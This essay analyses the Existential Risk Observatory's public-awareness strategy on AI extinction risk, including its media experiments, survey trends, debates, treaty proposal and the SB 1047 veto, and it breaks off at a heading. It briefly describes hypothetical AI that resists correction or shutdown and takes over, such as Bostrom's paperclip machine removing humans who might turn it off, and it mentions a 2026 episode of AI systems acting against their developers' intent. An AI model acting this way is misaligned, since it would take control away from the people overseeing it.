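# Ruben Dieleman and the Existential Risk Observatory: public awareness as a way to reduce AI risk

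## Why Dieleman and ERO put public awareness first

The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) is a small Dutch nonprofit that tries to reduce the risk of human extinction, above all from artificial intelligence, by informing the public about it. Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable-energy engineer by training, founded it in Amsterdam in May 2021. According to his OECD contributor page, *Otto Barten*, he did so when he realised that existential risks mattered even more than climate. Ruben Dieleman has campaigned for ERO, but Barten did not list him among the team at the launch, and no dated account of his role has surfaced. No article or interview in which Dieleman explains the strategy has surfaced either, and the written case for putting public awareness first is mostly Barten's.

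The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk, or x-risk, in 2002 as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential (reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*). With AI, the fear is mostly about control. Developers may build a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, its goals may differ from the ones they meant to give it, and people may be unable to correct it or switch it off. Colin van Heezik (2023), in *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* ("Runaway superintelligence"), a critical article in the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, retells Bostrom's best-known illustration. A superintelligent machine instructed to make as many paperclips as possible would do better without humans, because they might turn it off and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips.

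Other scenarios involve autonomous weapons or an engineered virus, and researchers have not settled which of them deserve the most worry. ERO is working on that question with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute in *Solving the Right Problem*, a review of how AI could lead to catastrophe. On its LinkedIn page, ERO puts the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years, from all causes, at one in six. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the same number in *The Precipice* (2020), but his estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including ones that people survive.

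### From talent and money to laws

Otto Barten (2021) first explained the strategy in *Introducing the Existential Risk Observatory*. He posted it that August for readers who already cared about the problem, on the forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. He argued that public awareness was neglected. Researchers in the field understandably put research first, most people had never heard of existential risk, and he knew of no organisation that specialised in explaining it to them. If more people knew, he expected large increases in talent, funding, the number of institutes working on the problem, the priority it gets even from those who already know of it, and the diversity of the people involved. He thought this diversity would make the response more robust.

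Regulation is not among the five. When ERO mentioned the state in its early work, it was mainly as a source of research money. In its 2022 op-eds, ERO asked the Dutch government for easy first measures such as extra AI safety research.

This version of the argument requires fairly little of the public. It assumes that outreach is neglected, so that one more article makes a difference, and that a few readers have something to offer. Suppose one reader in a hundred thousand changes career or donates a large sum. An article with a million readers then yields ten such people, which would have been a good result for a field as small as AI safety was in 2021, even if every other reader soon forgot the article.

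By 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory had begun to put more emphasis on regulation. When it explained why it had organised a debate with politicians in Amsterdam, it named support for risk-reducing regulation first among the benefits of awareness, followed by the talent, funding and institutes of its original list. In November 2024 Barten made the argument about laws explicitly, using the example of SB-1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it that September. "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" Barten asked. He wrote that by ERO's measurements only around 15% of the US public was aware of AI existential risk, and he counted this among the main reasons why such bills, and bolder plans for national or international rules, fail.

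Charities call a step-by-step account of how their work leads to the result they want a theory of change. ERO's now has these steps:

1. A newspaper, magazine or broadcaster carries an item on AI and human extinction.
2. Some of the audience become aware. In ERO's surveys that means naming AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of human extinction within a century.
3. Some of those people become concerned.
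4. Concerned people support regulation.
5. Politicians notice the support and act on it.

ERO has run its own experiments on the early steps, surveying people before and after they see an item. The later steps are supported much more by argument.

Barten's rhetorical question supports only part of the chain. Voters are unlikely to press for a solution to a problem they have never heard of, so ignorance can plausibly block action, but they won't necessarily act once they know about the problem. Legislators also don't always wait for the public. For example, they set capital rules for banks and certification rules for aircraft that few voters could describe. The 2024 version works only if awareness makes the issue salient to a large share of the electorate, meaning that the issue influences how they vote or act.

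The argument also depends on informed people wanting regulation. They might instead want more research, want their own country to build the technology first, or decide that nothing can be done. A Dutch petition from 2023, which called on politicians to take control of AI, gives some reason for doubt. Joep Meindertsma, founder of PauseAI, a movement that campaigns for governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, helped to start it. He told van Heezik that his first draft had put more emphasis on existential risk, but that he and the other initiators shifted the focus to bias, disinformation and privacy because fewer people would have signed otherwise. The signatories were prominent people with reputations to protect, not a sample of the public. Still, they were willing to demand regulation, and by Meindertsma's account more emphasis on extinction would have put some of them off.

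ERO does not appear to share this doubt. On LinkedIn in spring 2025, it urged funders to judge projects only by how many people they convince, per dollar spent, that AI could make humanity go extinct. It predicted that safety policy would become far easier to pass if funders did this. A funder who followed this advice would be paying for step 2 and assuming that the rest of the chain would follow.

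### Op-eds, debates and a treaty

ERO started with newspapers. Barten preferred traditional media to social media because an op-ed leaves room for a careful message, while a social media post may have to be sensational to get noticed. He also thought that readers extend some of their trust in a newspaper to what it prints. His first target was a 25% increase in articles mentioning existential risk in major Dutch outlets. In January 2022, ERO announced that it had reached 29%. The national print media had published seven articles on existential risk and AI in 2021 without ERO's help, and ERO had added two, one in De Telegraaf, the country's largest newspaper, and one in the Amsterdam daily Het Parool.

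Two articles are a small sample for a percentage, and a count of articles measures what editors print, which may differ from what readers take in. Still, the articles had real reach, as the two newspapers claimed a combined readership of about 1.2 million. The method was also cheap and easy to copy. ERO found academic allies, hired a freelance press officer with experience in journalism, wrote the pieces with both, sent them to journalists who had shown an interest, and tried again after each rejection.

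For its expansion, ERO rated six countries on their need for more awareness and its own capacity to work there. It chose the Netherlands, where the need was relatively low but its network was good, and the United States, where it rated the need high and its capacity medium. China scored as high as the United States on need, but ERO had little capacity to work there. By November 2024, Barten counted four pieces in TIME and around 20 other media items over two years. He estimated that $35,000 would fund roughly two more pieces in leading media and ten supporting ones.

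ERO aims its debates at a much smaller audience. In 2023 it filled the largest debate hall in Amsterdam, 320 seats at the cultural centre Pakhuis de Zwijger, for an evening with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The panel included two members of parliament, Queeny Rajkowski of the governing centre-right VVD and Lammert van Raan of the Party for the Animals, according to Pakhuis de Zwijger's *Existential risks of artificial intelligence*. ERO said openly that it put MPs on stage with experts so that the experts would influence them. The evening cost less than €2,000 and took about four weeks' work from two senior staff.

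Both MPs asked for a follow-up meeting, and a journalist in the audience remarked that AI existential risk was "now suddenly a thing". ERO had chosen not to invite a sceptic because it thought one might get in the way of its goals and that the opposing view already had plenty of platforms. Several attendees said they would have liked more of a debate. The MPs' openness at the event is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond once someone argued the other side. ERO did not expect them to start legislating. It wrote that they were extremely busy and that this was "just one of fifty issues" for them.

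That remark may be the best argument for the later version of the strategy, although ERO did not use it that way. An MP can agree with everything Russell says and still have forty-nine other issues to deal with, most of which voters care about.

A second evening event in Amsterdam followed. The speakers listed in Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it* are Connor Leahy, chief executive of the London AI safety company Conjecture; Meindertsma of PauseAI; and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, an MP for the liberal party D66, whose motion for more AI safety research had just passed parliament unanimously.

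In October 2023 ERO took the format to Britain, where it had rated the need for awareness as low the year before. It went because the British government was hosting the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of world leaders and AI companies at Bletchley Park. ERO and Conjecture held two AI Summit Talks beforehand. The first, on 10 October at London's Conway Hall, featured the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the Conservative MP Sir Robert Buckland, and drew more than 250 people. The second took place on 31 October at Wilton Hall, just outside Bletchley Park. In its invitation, ERO complained that society would have no say at the summit, since only 150 people could attend, and offered the talks as a way to take part. *AI Summit Talks featuring Professor Stuart Russell*, the event page by ERO and Conjecture, lists speakers from a narrow section of society, including the investor Jaan Tallinn,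 a journalist from The Economist and a senior Dutch civil servant. For the Paris summit of February 2025 ERO arranged *AI Safety Debate with prof. Yoshua Bengio*, with the Turing Award winner as keynote speaker and journalists from TIME and The Economist on the panel.

ERO would like governments to use the public's support to sign a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Barten proposed it in TIME in November 2024 and developed it in a 2025 paper with Rebecca Scholefield and Samuel Martin. They recommend that governments regulate the development of any model above a threshold of computing power. Developers of these models would have to submit them to evaluations and adversarial testing, and submit their own security and governance to audits. Cloud providers would have to know and report who rents large amounts of computing power, and inspectors would verify compliance through the chip supply chain.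 Unusually, states would agree to the terms now but apply them only when agreed warning signs appeared. This arrangement is meant for a world that doesn't yet have the political will for a binding treaty. Barten also discussed the treaty, and the role public awareness would play in it, in the podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025).

### The elite route

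Most people who worried about AI extinction before 2023 did not try to convince the public. Effective altruists especially avoided journalists. A commenter on ERO's 2022 results thought they feared being misquoted or having stories bent to fit a narrative, and that op-eds mostly avoided these problems. The alternative was to convince the people in charge. Van Heezik, drawing on reporting by Politico, writes that in Washington, Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded think tanks that supplied experts to advise politicians and sometimes draft legislation. In Britain, the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the Financial Times in April 2023 of a race to "God-like AI", and within months the government had put him in charge of its AI taskforce. That October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted an expert statement on extinction risk with approval.

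So the elite route put extinction on a government's agenda within a year of ChatGPT's release, without a mass campaign. That counts against any strong claim that the public has to come first. But Sunak paired his warning with a new research institute and a promise not to rush into regulation. In 2021, ERO hoped for roughly what the insiders got, which was attention, money and institutes. It now wants binding law, on which they achieved much less.

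ERO's practice combines elements of the two approaches. After a year of op-eds, it concluded that the process was really "to inform leaders of the societal debate, who then inform others", and that most of this happened through personal contact. It also organised drinks where journalists and effective altruists could talk. Although it addresses the public, ERO still depends on the wealthy donors behind the think tanks. Its funders include Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and invested in the AI company Anthropic. Barten describes the grants from ERO's established funders as relatively modest, and said in November 2024 that the money would last about five months.

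Barten also puts awareness ahead of protest, because he thinks activism won't really work until the public is informed. He still considers PauseAI useful, since demonstrations are one way people hear about the risk. He and PauseAI's Meindertsma wrote an op-ed in favour of a pause, and Barten has since announced TakeOverBench, a website by ERO and PauseAI that tracks how close AI systems are to the abilities a takeover would require.

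Other groups now also try to reach large audiences. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI argue that people who worry about extinction from AI should treat a civic movement as a core intervention, because it could make governance efforts more likely to succeed. They call this work badly neglected, much as Barten said of media outreach in 2021. By January 2026 ControlAI, a campaign group whose founder Andrea Miotti had sat on ERO's panel at Wilton Hall, was addressing the general public with a video and a page of expert warnings. It told visitors that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that countries must coordinate to stop anyone from building it, and it displayed endorsements from politicians such as Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former British defence secretary. Barten's 2021 claim that nobody specialised in informing the public is therefore no longer true. This weakens the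 original case for funding ERO in particular, though his later argument about laws doesn't depend on which group informs the public.

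## What one article or video does to a reader's view of AI risk

When Otto Barten introduced ERO in 2021, he wrote that there was very little research on how best to explain existential risk to a general audience, and that ERO would do some of its own. Alexia Georgiadis, a researcher at ERO, wrote the paper on the first of ERO's two experiments. Barten (2023) reported the main results in *Paper Summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

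### Fifty people per item

ERO ran the first experiment in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It consisted of ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch adults from Prolific, an online panel of paid participants. In each survey, participants answered the same questions before and after reading one article or watching one video. The items included an opinion piece from the Washington Post, three articles from Dutch newspapers, a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's warnings, and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie titled "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E".

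ERO used two indicators. For the first, Human Extinction Events, ERO asked its awareness question and had participants rank the three causes of extinction they named. ERO counted the article or video as effective for anyone who afterwards added AI to the list or ranked it higher. "Robots" and "computers" counted as AI, but "technology" did not, according to Barten's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The second indicator, Human Extinction Percentage, is the probability a participant gives that AI will cause human extinction within a century.

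On the first indicator, an average of 40% of participants became more aware, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. Participants' mean estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Views changed more among women than men, and more among people with a bachelor's degree than others. Support for military involvement in AI did not rise, which is mildly reassuring to anyone who fears that informed people will mostly want their own country to build advanced AI first.

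Videos did better than articles, by 4.8 points on average. ERO reports the difference as statistically significant, but it compared only three videos with seven articles, and all three Dutch items were articles. The difference could come from the countries or from these particular videos. The CNN segment seems to have been especially effective, and the forum's readers disagreed about why. Geoffrey Miller suggested that Hawking's reputation as a genius explained it. Jakub Kraus replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects, and that most of the CNN video is an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, whom he considered an excellent speaker.

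In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, again with 50 people each, this time all Americans. It added a third indicator, Concern Level, which measures a participant's concern about AI existential risk from 0 to 10. It also asked about a six-month pause in AI training, the subject of a companion post, *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*.

| Item | Named AI for the first time or ranked it higher | Rise in mean extinction probability (points) | Rise in mean concern (points) |
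| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Economist, "How to stop AI going rogue" | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, interview with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| TIME, Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

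The first column looks much more impressive than the other two, but someone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity can list AI as one of three ways humanity could end just by remembering the video, without being convinced by it. Concern, which rose by about a point, is closer to what ERO needs for the next step of its theory of change.

### Do trusted outlets persuade more?

ERO concluded that items from reputable outlets have a greater impact. More than 80% of the participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or TIME said they had some trust in the outlet. For Fox News, the share was 55% among those who read the article and 62% among those who watched the video.

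With 50 people per item, chance can produce large gaps. The Economist's 52% is 22 points higher than Fox's 30%, with a 95% margin of error of 19 points. That margin understates the uncertainty, because the comparison is between the highest and lowest of seven results. If all seven items had been equally effective, the highest and lowest would still typically have been about 19 points apart.

Combining items slightly strengthens ERO's case. The four best items averaged 49%, which is 19 points higher than the two Fox items, give or take 11. That average leaves out Barten and Yampolskiy's article, but if it did no better than the Fox items, the trusted outlets would still be about 15 points ahead. So the Fox items probably were weaker on this indicator.

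This doesn't show that trust was the reason, because the content also differed. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while Yudkowsky argued in TIME that shutting AI down was the only way to deal with the threat. The two TIME articles are the best evidence against ERO's explanation, because one had the largest effect on readers' estimates of extinction probability and the other tied for the smallest, even though both appeared in the same magazine. The Fox video did as well as The Economist on the same indicator. ERO acknowledged that these results conflict with its claim. It suggested that a few very high answers had pulled up the average for the Fox video, since the median moved much less.

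*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, compared a fearful article with a hopeful one and a mixture of the two. Barten commented that with only one article per emotion, something else about the articles might explain the difference. The same objection applies to ERO's own comparison of outlets and to its tentative finding that longer items work better. Factors other than length may matter, since a Washington Post article did much worse than a Salon article of similar length.

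A better test would give everyone the same article and randomly vary the name of the newspaper at the top. It would need around 370 people per version to reliably detect a 10-point difference. Experiments of that size are feasible, since *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with headlines that had 10,800 participants in total.

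### No comparison group

ERO's experiments, which had 850 participants, included no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing an item about AI in between. It is therefore hard to know how much of the change the item caused. People may think more about AI simply because they are repeatedly surveyed about it. They can also guess what the researchers hope to find, and some will answer accordingly.

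*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which describes a poll of about 570 Americans by the research group AI Impacts, shows how much a comparison can matter. Participants gave their probability that advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and gave their probability again. One of the eleven was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The decoy was among the worst at raising people's probabilities and among the best at seeming compelling, and overall its results were much like those of the real arguments.

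Vasco Grilo, a commenter on ERO's first study, noticed another problem. ERO coded a fall in a participant's probability of extinction as "no effect". In the main AI Impacts poll, 20% of people raised their probability, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it. ERO's rule would have recorded an effect on the 20% and no effect on the 15%. Barten replied that the paper also looked at average changes, and that its methodology section should have made this clearer. This answers the objection for the rise from 13.5% to 20.3%, because an average includes the falls. The problem is also small for the list of extinction events, since few participants had AI on their list at the start.

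Another commenter, Peter Wildeford, warned against drawing conclusions from Prolific data without reweighting the sample, because the panel is quite liberal and educated, and 74% of it had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. This skew could easily affect the comparison with Fox News, but it can be fixed. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities put nearly the same open question to 1,452 Britons on Prolific, it excluded people who typed nonsense and weighted the remaining answers by age, education, vote and other characteristics. Barten has since called ERO's way of measuring awareness rough, and said some participants clearly don't take all the questions seriously.

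Still, I would not put the whole effect down to these flaws, because experiments with comparison groups point in the same direction.

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander assigned his readers to one of four essays on AI risk or to an unrelated placebo essay, depending on the last digit of their birth date. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), concern rose by about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and each group that read about AI was more concerned afterward than the placebo group. Concern rose by 0.8 points among people who had been only a little familiar with the topic. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. Even with more than 3,000 participants, Alexander found no significant differences between the four essays, which is another reason to doubt ERO's ranking of items, which is based on 50 people per item.

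Alexander's readers were an unusual group, and one of them wondered whether the experiment would replicate if someone less beloved ran it. Johanna used a broader sample of 1,200 Americans and randomly assigned each person to read one of her three articles or none. The fearful article raised from 2% to 9% the share of people who rated AI existential risk as extremely high. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. She asks readers to treat the results with caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses, but her experiment is stronger evidence than ERO's own two that public concern can lead to regulation.

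### How many minds an op-ed changes

ERO's experiments didn't measure how long the effect lasts, because they ended as soon as participants had answered the second set of questions. Barten assumed, based on earlier research, that about half of it would persist. He had already used this assumption in January 2022, when he posted ERO's first results. He cited the two Dutch newspapers' claimed readership of 1.2 million, along with research suggesting that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed and that about half of those changes last. Multiplying these numbers gives 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of mind, or about 1% of Dutch people between 20 and 65.

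*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) is probably the source of the percentages. The study recruited about 3,600 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to read one of five published op-eds or nothing. The op-eds defended libertarian positions on subjects such as a flat tax and spending on railways. Readers ended up 0.4 to 0.9 points closer to the author's view on a seven-point scale than people who read nothing. About half of the effect remained after ten days, and it had hardly shrunk further after thirty.

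Coppock and his co-authors suggest that the immediate effect comes partly from what readers learn, which lasts, and partly from having the subject fresh in their minds, which doesn't. If this is right, the rise in ERO's awareness indicator may fade by more than half, because having AI fresh in mind is enough for readers to list it.

The larger error in the reach estimate is the 1.2 million figure, which includes people who read the newspaper only for the sport or the crossword. Coppock and colleagues guessed that between half and nearly all of a newspaper's readers look at the opinion section, and that at most a quarter of those read any given op-ed. An op-ed's readers would then equal about 12–24% of the newspaper's circulation. If the same share applies to ERO's 1.2 million, 150,000 to 290,000 people read its op-eds, and roughly 11,000 to 29,000 of them had a lasting change of mind.

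This is probably still too high. Anyone who reads both newspapers counts twice, and people in an experiment may read more attentively than ordinary readers. Coppock and his co-authors call the effects they measured a likely upper bound for this reason. They also describe an earlier study in which Jerit, Barabas and Clifford found large effects of newspaper stories on some attitudes in the laboratory but only weak evidence of any effect in the field.

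Even 11,000 people would be plenty for finding talent and donors, but they are only about 0.1% of Dutch people of working age, which is very little for passing laws. For that, ERO would need many articles that keep reaching new people. Op-eds are at least cheap. Coppock and his co-authors estimate that they cost 50 cents to $3 per mind changed.

### When readers hear the other side

ERO's participants saw one article or video and then answered the questions without hearing from anyone who disagreed. In its first poll, of 40 people, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one participants lowered their probability of catastrophe, often while saying that they found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, probabilities rose overall, but the average rise in the main poll of 500 people was only about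 1.3 points, compared with 6.8 in ERO's first study.

Short written arguments may be less persuasive than a good video, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. AI Impacts also calls its poll "small and scrappy", and it compared different rounds instead of randomly deciding who saw the counterarguments. But a split of 21 to 7 would be unusual if people were moving at random. The argument from expert opinion did worst, which should interest ERO because it relies heavily on well-known experts. One commenter plausibly suggested that the experts may have seemed reassuring, since the argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while participants started with an average of 24%.

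*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an event at Harvard in March 2026 where counterarguments had less effect. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues. Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, the mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

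Newcomers raised their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This is encouraging for ERO, since most newspaper readers are newcomers too. However, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and 93% of the 89 people already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which again had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report higher numbers.

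The most obvious difference from the AI Impacts poll is that Soares could answer the objections. A commenter on the poll had suggested testing this by adding a response below each counterargument. An op-ed writer usually can't respond when a sceptic's column appears the following week, but can respond to a sceptic at a debate. ERO might therefore have lost less than it feared by inviting one to Amsterdam.

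## Public awareness since 2022 and its link to policy

ERO's media experiments measured people's responses in the minutes after they saw an article or video. Since December 2022, ERO has also repeated its open-ended question about the three most likely causes of human extinction with different groups of Americans on Prolific. It compares the share of each group that names AI to find out whether the wider public is becoming more aware.

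| Survey | Aware | Margin of error with 300 people (points) | Average gain per month since the previous survey (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% | 3 | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | 4 | 1.3 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 4 | 0.3 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | 5 | about 1.3 |

The newest figure comes from Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which Barten posted by 30 August 2026. The 10-point rise since December has a margin of error of about 7 points. If awareness hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The 3-point rise between 2023 and 2024 could easily be noise, but the rise over the whole series is far too large for that.

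The title of Barten's post also claims that "the curve is steepening", but in the text he calls this more speculative because he has so few data points. His caution is justified. A straight line from 15% in April 2024 to 34% in August 2026 would pass through about 29% in December 2025. ERO measured 24% that month, plus or minus 5 points, so awareness may have risen at a steady pace for more than two years.

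The early samples don't quite match the later ones. Barten now describes the series as surveys of 300 people living in the United States, but the December 2022 study had 500 participants, some of them Dutch. The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO) may have left the Dutch participants out when it calculated the first awareness figure, which it originally gave as 6.9%. That figure matches 24 people out of 350, but no whole number of people out of 500 or 300 rounds to 6.9%. The April 2023 study had 350 participants according to ERO's report on awareness, but 300 according to the companion post on a moratorium. These discrepancies are too small to threaten the overall trend. The awareness report also describes the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178%. The growth is 78%, since the second figure is 178% of the first.

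A more serious limitation is that Prolific's members aren't typical Americans, so the survey doesn't support a claim about "34% of the US public". Barten himself says the number isn't very meaningful on its own. Comparing Prolific surveys over time partly solves this, as long as the panel hasn't changed. It may have, since people who do paid tasks online could be encountering AI at work sooner than most.

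### What the open question leaves out

ERO's survey can count people as unaware even if they know the argument that AI could cause human extinction. To count as aware, they have to think of AI without a prompt and choose it over nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids as one of their three answers. A poll that asks about AI directly requires neither and gives higher numbers. In YouGov's *Americans are increasingly likely to say AI will negatively affect society*, from mid-2025, 43% of Americans said they were concerned about AI causing human extinction. ERO's figure about half a year later was 24%.

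YouGov has also asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. In 2023 about 17% picked AI or robots, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change, according to Rethink Priorities (2024). In April of that year, 12% had named AI in response to ERO's open question. The samples differ, but listing AI as an option seems to have raised the share by only a few points. Most people who didn't pick AI had just seen it on the list, so they can't simply have failed to think of it.

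When Otto Barten posted the 24% result on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that people may be aware of the claims about AI but consider other risks more likely. Barten accepted the point but doubted that it mattered much, because he thinks very few people have three other serious extinction worries. YouGov's numbers suggest that more people do than he assumes, and that ERO's figure may therefore rise when other fears fade. The pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine were both recent in December 2022, and some people may since have dropped such fears from their lists, leaving room for AI. ERO could check this because it has the full lists.

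At least one other measure has moved the opposite way. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Such a steep fall is surprising, and differences between the surveys might explain part of it. But more people could connect AI with extinction while fewer worry about it, especially if they hear the claim often and nothing happens to them.

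### ERO's share of the rise

ERO attributed the first increase to the news coverage that followed ChatGPT's release. By April 2023, at least 80% of the participants in each of its surveys knew of the chatbot. Barten suggests that the latest increase came from faster progress in AI and what he calls the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, when the media paid a lot of attention to AI systems behaving in ways their developers hadn't intended. Both explanations are plausible, and the causes they describe are largely unrelated to ERO's work.

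Judging by ERO's own numbers, its direct contribution was small. If Prolific's members were typical of American adults, a rise of 27 points would be about 70 million people. Barten has estimated that ERO's media work changed the minds of around 1.8 million people in total, and he suspects that the audience figures behind this estimate are too high. Even if all of them were American, they would make up less than 3% of the rise. The estimate leaves out anyone ERO reached indirectly, for example through a journalist who came to a debate and later wrote about the subject. This indirect influence could matter more than the op-eds, but nobody has measured it.

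The American series is also poorly suited to measuring ERO's influence, because ERO is most active in the Netherlands. If ERO regularly asked its question both there and in a similar country where it does little, such as Denmark, a faster rise in awareness among the Dutch would be some evidence that its work has an effect.

### Does awareness produce support for a pause?

The next step in ERO's theory of change is for concerned people to support regulation. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium and Government Intervention* reports ERO's second media study, which in April 2023 asked participants about a six-month pause on training AI systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Before seeing an article or video, 22% said that the US government should impose a moratorium if the AI companies didn't pause quickly themselves, and 35% said so afterwards. If "maybe"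 counts as support, the shares are 56% and 69%. ERO concluded that most participants wanted development either halted or considered for a pause, but that majority includes the people who answered "maybe".

Some of the items argued for the policy that ERO then asked about. CNN's interview was about why AI experiments "must be paused", and CNBC's was about why AI "needs a six-month pause". Support for a government moratorium was highest after these two items, at 44% and 52%. Fox News was the exception to the general increase, and neither of its items was mainly a case for a pause. Participants may therefore have taken the policy from the item instead of working it out from the danger. This gives ERO a reason to put a demand in every op-ed, but it also means we can't tell from the experiment how much support awareness produces by itself.

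Many people support restrictions without being aware in ERO's sense. On 14 April 2023 Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and weighted their answers to represent the population. More people supported curbs on AI than opposed them, although few considered AI the most likely cause of extinction. PauseAI's *Polls and surveys* includes a poll in which 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Otto Barten acknowledges that some unaware people support far-reaching regulation, but he thinks a majority is unlikely to support rules aimed specifically at extinction rather than, say, job losses. However, a law can reduce the risk of extinction even if people support it for other reasons.

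### The California bill

Barten cited SB-1047 as evidence that low awareness blocks regulation, and the bill is a good test of his argument. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to run safety tests, submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off the models they controlled.

Californians appear to have supported SB 1047. Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Popularity of CA SB1047* reports that 59% of the state's voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it, with slightly higher support among people working in tech. The institute campaigned for the bill, and many respondents had probably never heard of it until the pollster described it. Opponents had their own poll, and readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten argued over which to believe, calling the opponents' poll biased and pointing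 to another whose wording people from both sides had worked out together. The exact level of support is uncertain, but there is little sign that public opposition was an obstacle to the bill.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also said he shared the bill's safety objectives and announced a new effort to design guardrails (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). His stated reasons may not have been his real ones. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry,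 and the Future of Life Institute's *Statement Veto of SB 1047* blames "furious lobbying". On either account, Newsom and the people lobbying him had already heard of AI risk.

The bill didn't begin with public awareness either. In *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that someone he knows was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and worked out her pitch in the car on the way. Months later, she learned that he had taken it to heart and was looking for a way to help. The conversation helped produce a bill that reached the governor's desk when ERO's figure for public awareness was about 15%.

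Barten's claim that bills like this fail largely because the public doesn't see the problem looks wrong in this case. A weaker version is more convincing. Voters told pollsters they supported the bill, but it wasn't salient to them. Few were likely to hold a veto against Newsom at the next election, whereas the companies cared a great deal. Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), argue more generally that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues that aren't salient to the public. They expect American AI policy to favour the industry unless large numbers of people mobilise, and point to the political success of the cryptocurrency lobby and to new campaign funds for candidates who oppose AI regulation.

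ERO's surveys provide little evidence about salience. It came closest in April 2023, when it asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rose by between 0.1 and 1.5 points, depending on the item. But someone eager to vote might vote against a pause, and a question about a single-subject referendum doesn't make people weigh AI against issues like rents or healthcare. Asking people to name the most important problems facing the country would be more useful, because someone who lists AI when ERO asks about extinction might not think of it when asked about the country's problems.

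The veto also fits the view that policymakers' awareness matters more than the public's. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post, agrees with ERO that low awareness is holding back regulation, but focuses on the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers. Its author believes most of them don't think the problem exists. If this view is right, meeting one minister could do more to advance regulation than reaching a million readers. Newsom is an awkward example for this view too, since he accepted the bill's aim but rejected the bill.

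### The Dutch motion

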